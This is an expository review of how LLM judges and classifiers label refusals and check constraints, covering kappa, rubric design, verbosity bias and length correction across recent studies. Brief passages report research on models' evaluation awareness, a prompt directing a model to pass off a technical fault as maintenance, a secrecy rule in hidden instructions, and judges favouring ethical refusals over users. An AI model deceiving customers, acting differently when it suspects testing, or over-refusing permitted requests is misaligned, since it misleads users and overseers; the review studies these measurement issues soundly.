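Trained classifiers don't always beat simple matching. Wang and colleagues' classifier did far better than string matching on survey replies, but in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026), a simple matcher did better than the best of four trained classifiers. The test used about 2,000 replies to a psychological questionnaire and two sets of exam questions. The matcher splits an option such as "3. sometimes" into "3" and "sometimes", gives the option credit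 for each part that appears in the reply, and picks the option with the most credit. If nothing matches or two options tie, it labels the reply "None".

The training data may explain the different results. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on hand-labelled replies, while Stroligo and colleagues trained theirs largely on template sentences with answer options filled in. They also discarded replies their annotators disagreed on, so the test lacks some of the hardest cases.

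The matcher's "None" label would be a poor measure of refusal because it also covers irrelevant replies and replies that name two options. It can also miss refusals. For example, the matcher would probably record "I can't answer, because people sometimes read this question differently" as a vote for "sometimes".

### The same labels, three refusal rates

A classifier with more labels lets the researcher decide later what counts as declining. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) used a five-label classifier on replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt. An ethical refusal cites a concern such as harm or legality, and a technical refusal cites a limitation such as a lack of current data. Ethical and technical disclaimers mention such a concern or limitation but still attempt the task. All other replies count as normal.

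The published counts cover 99,876 replies and give very different refusal rates depending on which labels the researcher includes:

| What counts as declining | Replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals | 2,655 | 2.7% |
| Ethical and technical refusals | 5,857 | 5.9% |
| All refusals and disclaimers | 12,822 | 12.8% |

The classifier was trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies and has an accuracy of 88 percent. That figure doesn't show how far off the refusal rates are, because normal replies are much more common than refusals. If the classifier mistook 2 percent of the 87,000 normal replies for refusals, it would add about 1,700 false refusals, nearly a third of the number it found.

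### Partial refusals and nonsense

Judge models are nearly perfect at recording a decision that a reply states outright, as with Huang's dilemmas, but many refusals are less clear. Judge prompts based on XSTest therefore include a partial refusal label between full compliance and full refusal.

Suppose a judge labels 250 replies and finds 200 cases of full compliance, 30 partial refusals and 20 full refusals. The narrow refusal rate, which counts only full refusals, is 8 percent, and the wide rate, which also counts partial ones, is 20 percent. A person then checks the labels and disagrees with ten of the partial refusal labels. If the person calls those replies full refusals, the narrow rate rises to 12 percent and the wide rate stays at 20. If the person calls them full compliance, the narrow rate stays at 8 percent and the wide rate falls to 16. The agreement is 96 percent in both cases,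 so a study should also publish which labels the judge and the person each gave when they disagreed.

Some studies also need labels for replies that neither comply nor refuse. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) used activation steering to make models refuse more or less often. Steering too strongly can turn replies into nonsense, so the judge, Gemma 2 27B, labeled each reply as refusal, on-topic compliance, off-topic text or gibberish.

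Even with the extra label, the judge counted some nonsense as compliance. With one steering vector at its strongest setting, all 100 replies to prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, met the study's criterion for degenerate text, but the judge labelled 26 of them as compliance. On a second set of harmful prompts, it gave that label to 47 out of 100 replies. Bodin and colleagues exclude settings at which more than a tenth of replies degenerate, so these labels don't distort their main results. In a study without such a check, broken text would have raised the compliance rate.

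### When one label is rare

A well-trained chat model refuses most dangerous requests, so a labeller can score well without ever detecting compliance. Before any steering, the judge in *Genesis Steering* labelled 3 of 100 HarmBench replies from Tülu 3 8B as compliance, and 1 of 100 on the second set. A program that never reported compliance would have agreed with the judge on 97 percent of the HarmBench replies and 99 percent of the second set.

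Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of easy agreement. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Chance agreement is the probability that both labellers would give the same label if each assigned labels at random, using each label at its usual rate.

In an invented example, a person finds that 100 of 1,000 replies comply. The judge recognises 90 of these, but also labels 45 of the 900 refusals as compliance. They agree on 945 replies, or 94.5 percent. The person uses the compliance label 10 percent of the time and the judge 13.5 percent, so the chance agreement is:

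0.10 × 0.135 + 0.90 × 0.865 = 0.792

Observed agreement is 0.945 and agreement expected by chance is 0.792, so kappa is (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792), or 0.74. The gap between observed agreement and kappa reflects a real problem, since a third of the replies that the judge labels as compliance are refusals, and the measured compliance rate is 13.5 percent instead of 10.

The second column below shows the same judge, with the same error rates, on a test where half the replies comply:

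| | 100 of 1,000 comply | 500 of 1,000 comply |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant replies the judge recognises | 90 | 450 |
| Refusals it labels as compliance | 45 | 25 |
| Raw agreement | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| Kappa | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Compliance rate according to the judge | 13.5% | 47.5% |

Raw agreement is lower in the second test and kappa is higher, even though the judge's accuracy on each kind of reply is unchanged. Kappas from tests with different refusal rates are therefore hard to compare. The kappa of 0.493 that Gringras reports for refusal prompts may partly reflect how rare one of the labels was. The judge's two error rates are more informative than raw agreement or kappa. Here it mislabels 10 percent of compliant replies and 5 percent of refusals.

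### Two rubrics for one judge model

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) provides a more extreme case. The paper measures how often a model's text expresses suspicion that it is being tested. GPT-5.4 scored 30,000 pieces of text twice, with a different rubric each time. The first rubric uses a scale from 0 to 3 and defines every score. Only remarks tied to evaluation or observation count, and the judge must choose the lower score when in doubt. The second rubric uses a scale from 0 to 100 and describes only the two ends.

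For Qwen3-8B, the two rubrics agreed on whether the score was above zero for 92.3 percent of 3,000 texts, but kappa was only 0.057. The first rubric gave a positive score to 5.4 percent of the texts (about 160) and the second to 3.1 percent (about 90), so chance alone would produce about 91.8 percent agreement. The published figures imply that only a dozen or so texts scored above zero on both rubrics, so nearly all the agreement was on texts that scored above zero on neither.

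For the Olmo 3 models trained further after pretraining, even the raw agreement was poor. Between 2.5 and 6.1 percent of the texts got a positive score under the first rubric, compared with 57 to 67 percent under the second. Many texts got 0 out of 3 under the first rubric and about 98 out of 100 under the second.

Examples from several models suggest that any reasoning about instructions or an assigned role scored high under the second, looser rubric. In one, a customer asks why a streaming service is down, and the prompt tells the model to describe a technical fault as scheduled maintenance. The model's reasoning plans how to phrase this and never mentions a test. It scored 0 out of 3 under the first rubric and 98 out of 100 under the second. Heidari and colleagues read 80 texts that had scored 0 under the first rubric and at least 75 under the second, and only four explicitly referred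 to evaluation.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the wording made the difference. The rubrics differ in their scale, their definitions, the rule for doubtful cases and the meaning of the top score. As printed, they also label the text differently, as internal thinking in one and as a final answer in the other. Heidari and colleagues did not compare either rubric's scores with human ratings.

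A refusal rubric can leave the same kind of gap as a rubric for evaluation awareness. If a prompt covers only how strongly a reply refuses, the judge has to decide whether a long warning followed by full help counts as a refusal. Two studies could then use the same judge model on the same replies and publish very different refusal rates.

### Written verdicts and yes/no probabilities

A judge that checks a criterion is a language model answering a yes/no question, so researchers must also choose how to read its answer. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to do this with Qwen3 models of four sizes. The judge received a prompt, a reply and one criterion, and decided whether the reply met the criterion. The researchers either had the judge write a verdict, used first-token scoring with "Yes" and "No",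 or trained a probe to predict the verdict.

The criteria come in two sets, general and science. The general set has six criteria per question, two for strict requirements and four for quality. Its score is the weighted share of correct decisions. The science set has six to eleven criteria per question. Its score is the macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on criteria that the reply met and on those it failed. A perfect score is 1 on both sets.

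| Judge | General: written | General: Yes/No probability | General: probe | Science: written | Science: Yes/No probability | Science: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The difference between the two methods did not always shrink as judges grew. On the general set, comparing probabilities raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 0.518 to 0.766, but the 8-billion-parameter judge only from 0.888 to 0.907. On the science set, however, the two methods were nearly level for the two smallest judges and far apart for the two largest.

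Unreadable verdicts may explain some of the low scores for written answers. Xie and colleagues treat a verdict that their software can't read as invalid, whereas comparing two probabilities always gives a yes or a no. Comparing probabilities avoids formatting failures, but it also hides cases where the judge would not have given a verdict.

Training can reverse which method scores higher. After Xie and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter judge to write yes/no verdicts, its written answers scored 0.902 on the general set and its probabilities scored 0.713. For the two larger judges, the probabilities still scored higher after the same training. A researcher would therefore have to test both methods on the particular judge.

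All these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, which supplied the reference labels. Xie and colleagues checked 600 of its decisions on the general set by hand and agreed with 90.9 percent, after weighting. Most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness and clarity. If the rest of the set is similar, a judge that always matched the human checkers would score only about 0.91. The differences between scores in the table from 0.893 to 0.914 are therefore weak evidence of which judge agrees more with people.

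The same problem affects the comparison with the probes. They were trained on GPT-4o's labels and may have learned its biases as well as its correct decisions, whereas the judges were not trained on those labels. Still, a probe on the smallest model scored about 0.8 on both sets, so even that model's activations contained much more information about the criteria than its written verdicts did.

Higher agreement with the reference labels also didn't always make a judge better for training another model. Xie and colleagues used several judges to score a model's replies during training. The 8-billion-parameter probe agreed more with GPT-4o than the 1.7-billion-parameter one, but the model trained with the larger probe scored lower, 0.506 against 0.643. The researchers suggest that the larger probes gave many replies scores close to the limit of the scale, which left few differences to learn from.

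### Checking criteria in long transcripts

Many large commercial judges don't return probabilities, so researchers have to rely on their written verdicts. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as judges on RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 yes/no decisions about rubric criteria. About two-thirds of the decisions concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The rest concern programming agents' transcripts, which average 49,400 tokens and include tool calls and failed attempts.

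Two groups of people labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4 percent, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. Peng and colleagues score the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. A judge that always answers yes therefore gets 50 percent, however rare the unmet criteria are.

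| Judge | Research reports | Programming transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People, before the final check | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge on each kind of text did about as well as the human labellers. The comparison probably favours the humans slightly, because the final labels are based on their labels. These judges date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. However, Peng and colleagues removed the roughly 6 percent of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the scores overstate how well judges would handle an unedited rubric.

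In one of their examples, condensed from a real case, an assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant declines, saying that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge correctly recognized the refusal, but it answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret, even though the criterion was about the instructions and the assistant had just disclosed one of them.

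Peng and colleagues found two common types of error. Judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, and sometimes added requirements that weren't in the criterion. The same judge could be strict on one kind of text and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required in the programming transcripts, but accepted near-matches in the research reports.

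The three leading commercial judges also made mostly different mistakes, and their errors overlapped on average by only 16.1 percent on reports and 20.6 percent on transcripts. A vote among different judges could therefore remove many errors, though the overlap figures alone don't prove it. Repeating a single judge's vote helped mainly up to three to five votes, because most of the remaining errors were ones the judge made every time.

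Stricter judge instructions, which required explicit and complete evidence, affected some models more than others. On programming transcripts, they raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5 27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2 points. The exact sizes are uncertain because these tests used a fifth of the data, only about 170 programming decisions.

When one request contained four or five criteria for a programming transcript, every judge tested did worse, often by more than ten points. For research reports, the effects were small and mixed.

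### Whole rubrics and automatic subcriteria

A comparison of grading methods by the research organisation RAND suggests that researchers should not always split a rubric into small questions, at least for refusals. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) used model replies to HarmBench requests. Three people had each graded every reply as 0 for a refusal or 1 for carrying out the harmful request, and the researchers added up the three grades to get a scale from 0 to 3.

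They tried four ways of instructing a judge on this set:

- **Single:** the judge gets the original rubric and grades the reply in one step.
- **Split:** another model turns the rubric into three criteria with three subcriteria each, and the researchers tune the weights on artificial examples.
- **Rewritten:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **Optimised:** a program called DSPy searches for instructions that reduce the error on artificial examples.

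The table gives the average distance between the judge's grade and the human grade, as a share of the whole scale. Lower is better.

| Judge | Single | Split | Rewritten | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.524 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.116 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.437 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.149 |

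Every judge graded most accurately with the single rubric. GPT-4.1's grades were off by an average of 0.098 of the scale with this rubric, or about 0.3 points out of 3, compared with about 0.7 for the split version. Optimisation did little harm to three judges' grades but made GPT-4.1's far less accurate. Four judges had almost the same error with the rewritten rubric, possibly because it led them all to give nearly every reply the same grade.

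Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuned methods adapted too closely to the artificial examples. A total built from nine subcriteria may also be a poor way to score refusals. The human grade for a plain refusal is 0, but a refusal that stays on topic and gives reasons could earn points on several subcriteria. The refund reply from the opening section got two of four points this way, even though it contained no decision.

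These results are compatible with RuVerBench's because the tasks differed. In RuVerBench, people wrote the criteria and labelled each one separately, and the judge had to find evidence for them in a very long transcript. At RAND, a model wrote the subcriteria, and the target was one overall grade for a shorter reply. Item-by-item checks seemed to help the weaker judges when Dev and colleagues used ready-made lists of items for biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.144. With only 48 questions, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

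A score of 1 or 2 on the HarmBench scale only means that the three graders disagreed, although Dev and colleagues interpret these middle values as partial compliance. A reply that gave half of the harmful instructions would get the full 3 points if all three graders judged that it carried out the request. The judges are all old, and none was a reasoning model, so the ranking of methods may not hold for current judges.

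### Do judges rate refusals as users do?

Some judge prompts ask how good a reply is, or which of two replies is better, instead of asking whether it declines. The judge's opinion of refusals then affects the result. Pasch compared the choices of Chatbot Arena users with those of two judge models on nearly 50,000 pairs of replies, using the five labels described earlier. These are the shares of comparisons in which each kind of reply won, lost or tied:

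| Rater | Normal reply won | Technical refusal won | Ethical refusal won | Ethical refusal lost | Ethical refusal tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 36% | 16% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 27% | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 24% | 27% | 58% | 15% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o judged them as when users did. This ratio exaggerates the difference in preference, because both judge models declared fewer ties than users did for every kind of reply. Ethical refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o as with users, so the additional wins correspond to the smaller number of ties.

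Pasch's regression gives a fairer comparison because it controls for the type of reply the refusal was up against, each reply's similarity to the prompt, and its length, since judges also tend to favour longer text. Compared with a normal reply, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by about 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. The judges were therefore more lenient than users only towards refusals that cited an ethical reason.

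Pasch attributes this to safety training, which teaches models to treat such refusals as good behaviour. Another possible factor is that the users had written the requests themselves and had reason to be annoyed by a refusal, while the judges were reading someone else's conversation. Ratings by people who had not written the requests would help separate the two explanations. Pasch does not take a position on whether the users or the judges are right.

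A judge can prefer ethical refusals and still label them correctly, so the study doesn't show that judges miscount refusals. The preference can affect labels more when the criterion is a matter of opinion, such as "Was the assistant's response appropriate?", than when it is closer to a matter of fact, such as "Did the assistant decline to do what the user asked?"

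## When judges prefer longer answers to answers that meet the constraints

Judges' preference for longer text, which Pasch controlled for, is a problem for yes/no decisions, where the best answer may be a single word. A judge that rewards length can score a reply that breaks an instruction to be brief above one that follows it.

### Padding, useful detail and broken constraints

Suppose a shop manager asks a model whether to approve a refund, and why. One reply gives a decision and a reason in 60 words. Another gives the same decision and reason but repeats itself until it reaches 180 words. A judge that prefers the longer reply shows verbosity bias, a preference for longer text when the extra length adds nothing the task requires.

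Now suppose the extra 120 words explain what the courier's record shows. The manager asked for reasons, so a judge that prefers this longer reply may be right.

If the manager had written "Answer in one word", the same explanation would be a mistake. That instruction is a constraint, an explicit requirement that a reply either meets or breaks. The explanation would still be true and relevant, but software that expects one word might not be able to use the reply.

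A judge model may prefer a longer reply that breaks the constraint for reasons other than verbosity bias. It may fail to account for the instruction, or its rubric may give the instruction too little weight.

### An invented one-word rubric

Suppose the shop's software asks the model, "Should the shop approve this refund? Answer in one word." The shop's rules forbid refunds when the courier recorded the weight of a full parcel, so the correct answer is "No." A judge grades this answer and a 200-word reply that reaches the same decision:

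| Criterion | Points available | "No." | 200-word reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives reasons | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Covers the relevant considerations | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Has a clear tone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses one word only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 8 |

The rubric is at fault here because it offers six points for content that a one-word answer can't contain. The judge applied it correctly, and a better judge would give the same grades.

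Giving the constraint more weight helps only if the weight is large. If the last criterion is worth w points, "No." scores 2 + w and the long reply scores 8, so the correct answer scores higher only if w is more than 6.

A penalty has the same threshold. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe grading software that allows negative weights and calculates:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria that apply) / (sum of the positive weights)

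The software limits the result to between 0 and 1. If a reply loses p points for breaking the one-word rule, "No." scores 2/8 and the long reply scores (8 − p)/8, so p also has to be more than 6 for "No." to score higher.

The researcher could instead give a reply no points unless it meets the constraint. The long reply then earns 0, and "No." keeps its 4 points. But 4 out of 10 still looks like a poor grade, even though it is the most a one-word answer can earn. If the researcher also removed the criteria for reasons and considerations, "No." would earn 4 out of 4.

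The rubric also gives no points for the right decision, so "Yes." would earn the same 4 points, and a 200-word argument for approving the refund would earn 8 without the condition.

### Do all judges reward length?

Controlled tests don't support the claim that every judge rewards length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of replies. For each pair, a model wrote a short reply to a question and then a longer version that was supposed to add detail but no new facts. The short replies averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. The judge could choose either reply or declare a tie. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter reply from the share for the longer one, so a positive score means a preference for length.

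In another 25 pairs, the longer answer was better. Soumik truncated complete answers from an average of 485 words to an average of 182, always cutting at the end of a sentence. The last column of the table below shows how often each judge preferred the complete answer.

| Judge | Length preference, plain prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning, a rubric and both orders | Complete answer preferred, plain prompt |
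|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred longer replies, GPT-4o was about neutral, and Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. Claude's score of −0.12 is a difference of six verdicts out of 50, so it could be due to chance. The scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much less likely to be due to chance.

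The test with truncated answers is most informative about Claude and GPT-4o. Both chose the complete answer almost every time, so they can recognise when a longer answer is better. The other three judges could have done well on this test just by choosing the longer answer.

The first test doesn't measure padding perfectly. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the reply that the model had tried to expand was shorter than the original. Soumik scored each verdict by actual length, so in those pairs the original counted as the longer reply. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

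A preference for formatting can look like a preference for length, since long replies often contain headings and lists. In pairs with the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose, with scores of +0.40 to +0.76. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time, while those four judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time.

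The same judge can also score longer answers higher in one task and lower in another. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) asked judges to compare replies with a reference passage and score them from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exact copies of the passage an average of 4.15, but only 1.20 when generic padding followed the copy. GPT-4o's average fell from 5.00 to 3.35, while three newer Claude models gave 5.00 in both cases. A reference passage may make padding easier to spot because it shows which content is extra.

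Judges may need help detecting excess length, because they can't mark a reply down for it otherwise. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini 3 Flash had to classify the length of replies in a small set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations. It identified 70 percent of the replies that were too short but only 14 percent of those that were too long.

### Ranking replies by the constraints they meet

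*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges rank replies by the constraints they meet. The benchmark has 842 instructions, averaging 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 replies from 16 models. Human annotators recorded which constraints each reply met, except where an instruction came with a script that could check them.

The benchmark ranks one reply above another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. An example from Wen and colleagues asks for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses no more than ten different letters, followed by a list of those letters. "I see three green trees in the street", with its eight letters listed, meets all the constraints. "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat" uses 13 different letters, so it ranks lower even with a correct list. "She sees bees at the tree" uses few enough letters but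 has only six words. The benchmark does not rank these last two sentences against each other, because each meets a constraint the other breaks.

Judges ranked the replies in two ways. In per-constraint judging, they received a list of the constraints and decided whether the reply met each one, and the reply's score was the share it met. In overall judging, they compared replies two at a time without the list. The table shows the Kendall correlation between each ranking and the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. A system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions to the model.

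| Judge | Single request: per constraint | Single request: overall | System prompt: per constraint | System prompt: overall | All instructions: per constraint | All instructions: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.561 | 0.589 | 0.555 | 0.489 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.523 | 0.521 | 0.523 | 0.410 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.409 | 0.189 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
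| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.359 | 0.397 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.202 | 0.098 | 0.296 | −0.062 | 0.238 | 0.054 |

Judging each constraint separately gave better rankings on average for every judge tested both ways. Gemini 3 Pro, which was tested only this way, had the highest score of any judge, 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people.

For single requests, however, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek did slightly better with overall judging, and GPT-5 mini did about equally well with either method. The advantage of per-constraint judging was larger when the instructions included a system prompt. Developers often put instructions such as "Answer in one word" in the system prompt, so per-constraint judging may be most useful for models that run inside other software.

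The comparison changes two things at once, because per-constraint judges receive the list of constraints and also give a separate verdict on each one. A judge that was given the list but compared answers overall might do nearly as well.

The results also don't show how many errors came from verbosity bias. The researchers checked that length did not distort the human preferences, so a judge couldn't score well just by favouring long or short replies. But a judge could have ranked a pair wrongly for many reasons other than length.

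Judges were better at confirming that a reply met a constraint than at detecting that it broke one. The F1 score combines the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.909 for met constraints and 0.681 for broken ones, and GPT-5.1 had 0.887 and 0.610. Judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints than on style, so a one-word limit should be among the easier constraints to check.

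### High accuracy, missed violations

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, tested judges only on individual constraints, but added a third label for constraints that a reply partly meets. Their benchmark has 141 instructions and 653 constraints. Human annotators found that the replies met 555 of the constraints, partly met 33 and failed 65.

A judge that always answered "met" would be right 85.0 percent of the time. Only three of the 11 combinations of judge and reasoning setting did better, and the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning was right 82.8 percent of the time, but it had the highest macro-F1 across the three labels, 0.637, compared with about 0.31 for always answering "met". A researcher who chose a judge by accuracy could therefore pick one that misses more violations.

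When a constraint was partly met, most judges labelled it "met" more often than "partly met". In a study of one-word answers, a judge that makes this kind of error could accept "No, the parcel was full". The judge's instructions should define a word limit as either met or broken.

The verdicts also depended on the layout of the judge's prompt. When Lee and colleagues reordered the constraints, changed their formatting or moved sections of the prompt, between 2.9 and 10.5 percent of the labels changed, depending on the judge.

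### Long non-answers and short refusals

A rubric can also favour long replies when the request sets no length limit. In *Beyond Recall*, models predicted how 14 historical people had behaved in episodes from their autobiographies, and judges scored the predictions from 1 to 5. The lowest score covered both refusals and wrong answers. Gulaya audited the scores and reported two problems in May 2026.

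Judges did not always give refusals the lowest score. In a sample of 192 refusals, 9.4 percent had an average score of at least 2, and 3.1 percent had at least 3. Refusals sometimes scored higher because they recited related facts while declining to make a prediction.

Longer replies tended to score higher when the model had received no information about the person, with a correlation of 0.60 between length and score. When the model had received a list of facts, the correlation was 0.01. Gulaya attributes the higher correlation to replies that hedged, listed loosely related facts or asked what the question meant.

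The merged level alone doesn't explain why longer replies scored higher. Some of the correlation may be justified, since models probably write more about people they know something about. But together the two problems can let a long non-answer outscore a short refusal, even though neither answers the question.

A judge's preference for longer answers can distort a measured refusal rate. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions, and each declines 40 and gets 20 wrong. The first model declines in one sentence, and the judge gives all 60 of its refusals and wrong answers the lowest score. The second adds related facts to 25 of its refusals, and the judge gives those a 2, which leaves 35 replies with the lowest score. A researcher who counts every reply with the lowest score as a refusal would report refusal rates of 60 and 35 percent, although both models declined 40 percent of the questions.

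The error may also vary between real models. Judges gave a score of at least 2 to 14.3 percent of refusals from the main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and to 26.3 percent of refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gulaya found that Sonnet often plausibly described the person's behaviour before declining to predict it. Researchers can avoid the problem by labelling refusals before the judge scores the quality of the remaining replies.

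### Separate verdicts and longer reasoning

Per-constraint judging costs more if the judge handles each constraint in a separate request, as Rao and Callison-Burch's software does. With three judges and an average of 5.4 constraints, each reply would need about 16 requests instead of three.

Scoring each constraint separately can also penalize one omission several times. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the model had to state that a video game was "R-rated" and explain why in no more than 50 characters, without emotion. It wrote only "R-rated". In the human labels, this counts as three failures out of five constraints, because the missing explanation also fails the requirements for its length and tone. A short answer could lose points this way even if each constraint seems reasonable.

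A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it gives its verdict before or after its explanation. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that judges that gave the verdict first were better at recognising criteria that a reply met, but worse at recognising those it failed. For a strict constraint, missing a failure is usually the more serious error. The judges were fairly small, and the correct labels came from a vote of three larger models, so the result may not hold for the strongest judges.

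Reasoning before the verdict can help a judge assess whether answers meet constraints. In IF-RewardBench, turning off GLM-4.6's reasoning lowered its per-constraint correlation from 0.422 to 0.284. With reasoning on, a majority vote over five attempts raised the correlation to 0.484 but used five times the compute.

In Soumik's test, however, step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o's length preference from −0.04 to +0.26. Adding a rubric and judging each pair in both orders gave +0.28. The rubric asked about completeness and depth of reasoning, which may favour longer replies, but it can't explain the rise to +0.26, which occurred without a rubric.

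More reasoning didn't make the judges worse overall. On LLMBar, a test that pairs a better reply with one that is only superficially appealing, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0 to 87.0 percent. Better agreement with people therefore doesn't prove that a judge has become less biased towards length. Soumik found no prompting method that reduced verbosity bias in all the judges.

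Researchers can also have the judge write its own rubric first, which reduced contradictory preferences by 16.1 percent in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). But a judge whose preferences are consistent can still favor longer answers over ones that meet the constraints.

### Checks by program and hard conditions

A program can check a one-word limit more reliably than a judge model. It removes punctuation and formatting marks from the reply, splits the rest at spaces and counts the words. It can then check the word against a list of accepted answers, so that "Maybe" doesn't count as a decision. The researcher has to decide in advance how to treat cases such as "No-go", and languages written without spaces need a different method.

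Programs can check word limits, required phrases and forbidden letters, but not tone or the quality of reasons. If a program checks those constraints, the judge only has to score the criteria that need interpretation.

A program that checks the constraint is especially useful when meeting the constraint is a condition for earning any points, because mistakes then change the score more. If a judge model misses the violation in the 200-word refund reply, the reply earns 10 points. The correct score under the ordinary rubric is 8, so the error is 2 points. If the constraint is a condition, the correct score is 0 and the error is 10 points.

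A condition also gives the same grade to small and large violations. "No, decline" would earn 0, just like the 200-word reply. This is appropriate if the shop's software accepts only one word, but harsh if a person reads the answer and merely prefers it short.

These zeros can hide refusals. The reply "I can't help with that" breaks the one-word rule and scores 0, just as a long reply that makes a decision does. This is the same problem Gulaya found in the lowest rubric level, so the researcher should record refusals before applying the condition.

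### Correcting for length

Another remedy is to adjust the results after judging. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates for comparisons between models. The general idea is to estimate how strongly a difference in length affects the judge's choices, and then calculate the expected result for replies of equal length. In a simple version:

log-odds that the judge prefers reply A = effect of quality + effect of length

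The log-odds of preferring A to B are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the judge prefers A 70 percent of the time, the log-odds are 0.85. Suppose the researcher estimates that A's greater length contributes 0.60. This leaves 0.25 for quality, which corresponds to preferring A 56 percent of the time.

The estimate has to come from the same judge and prompt, because the preference for length varied with both in Soumik's results. The correction can also remove credit that a reply deserves. The complete answers in Soumik's truncation test were better partly because they contained more, and a statistical adjustment can't easily distinguish useful detail from padding.

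Length control does not enforce constraints either. In the one-word example, it would reduce the long reply's advantage but would not penalize it for breaking the rule. Length control is better suited to comparing chat assistants on open questions than to scoring yes/no decisions.

### Judging only the decision

If the researcher only needs to know whether the model said yes or no, the judge can record the decision and ignore the rest of the reply. Judges were very reliable at this on Huang's dilemmas when the reply stated a decision clearly. A program could also extract the decision from a fixed line such as "Final answer: No" and pass only that line to the judge, so that the judge couldn't reward extra text.

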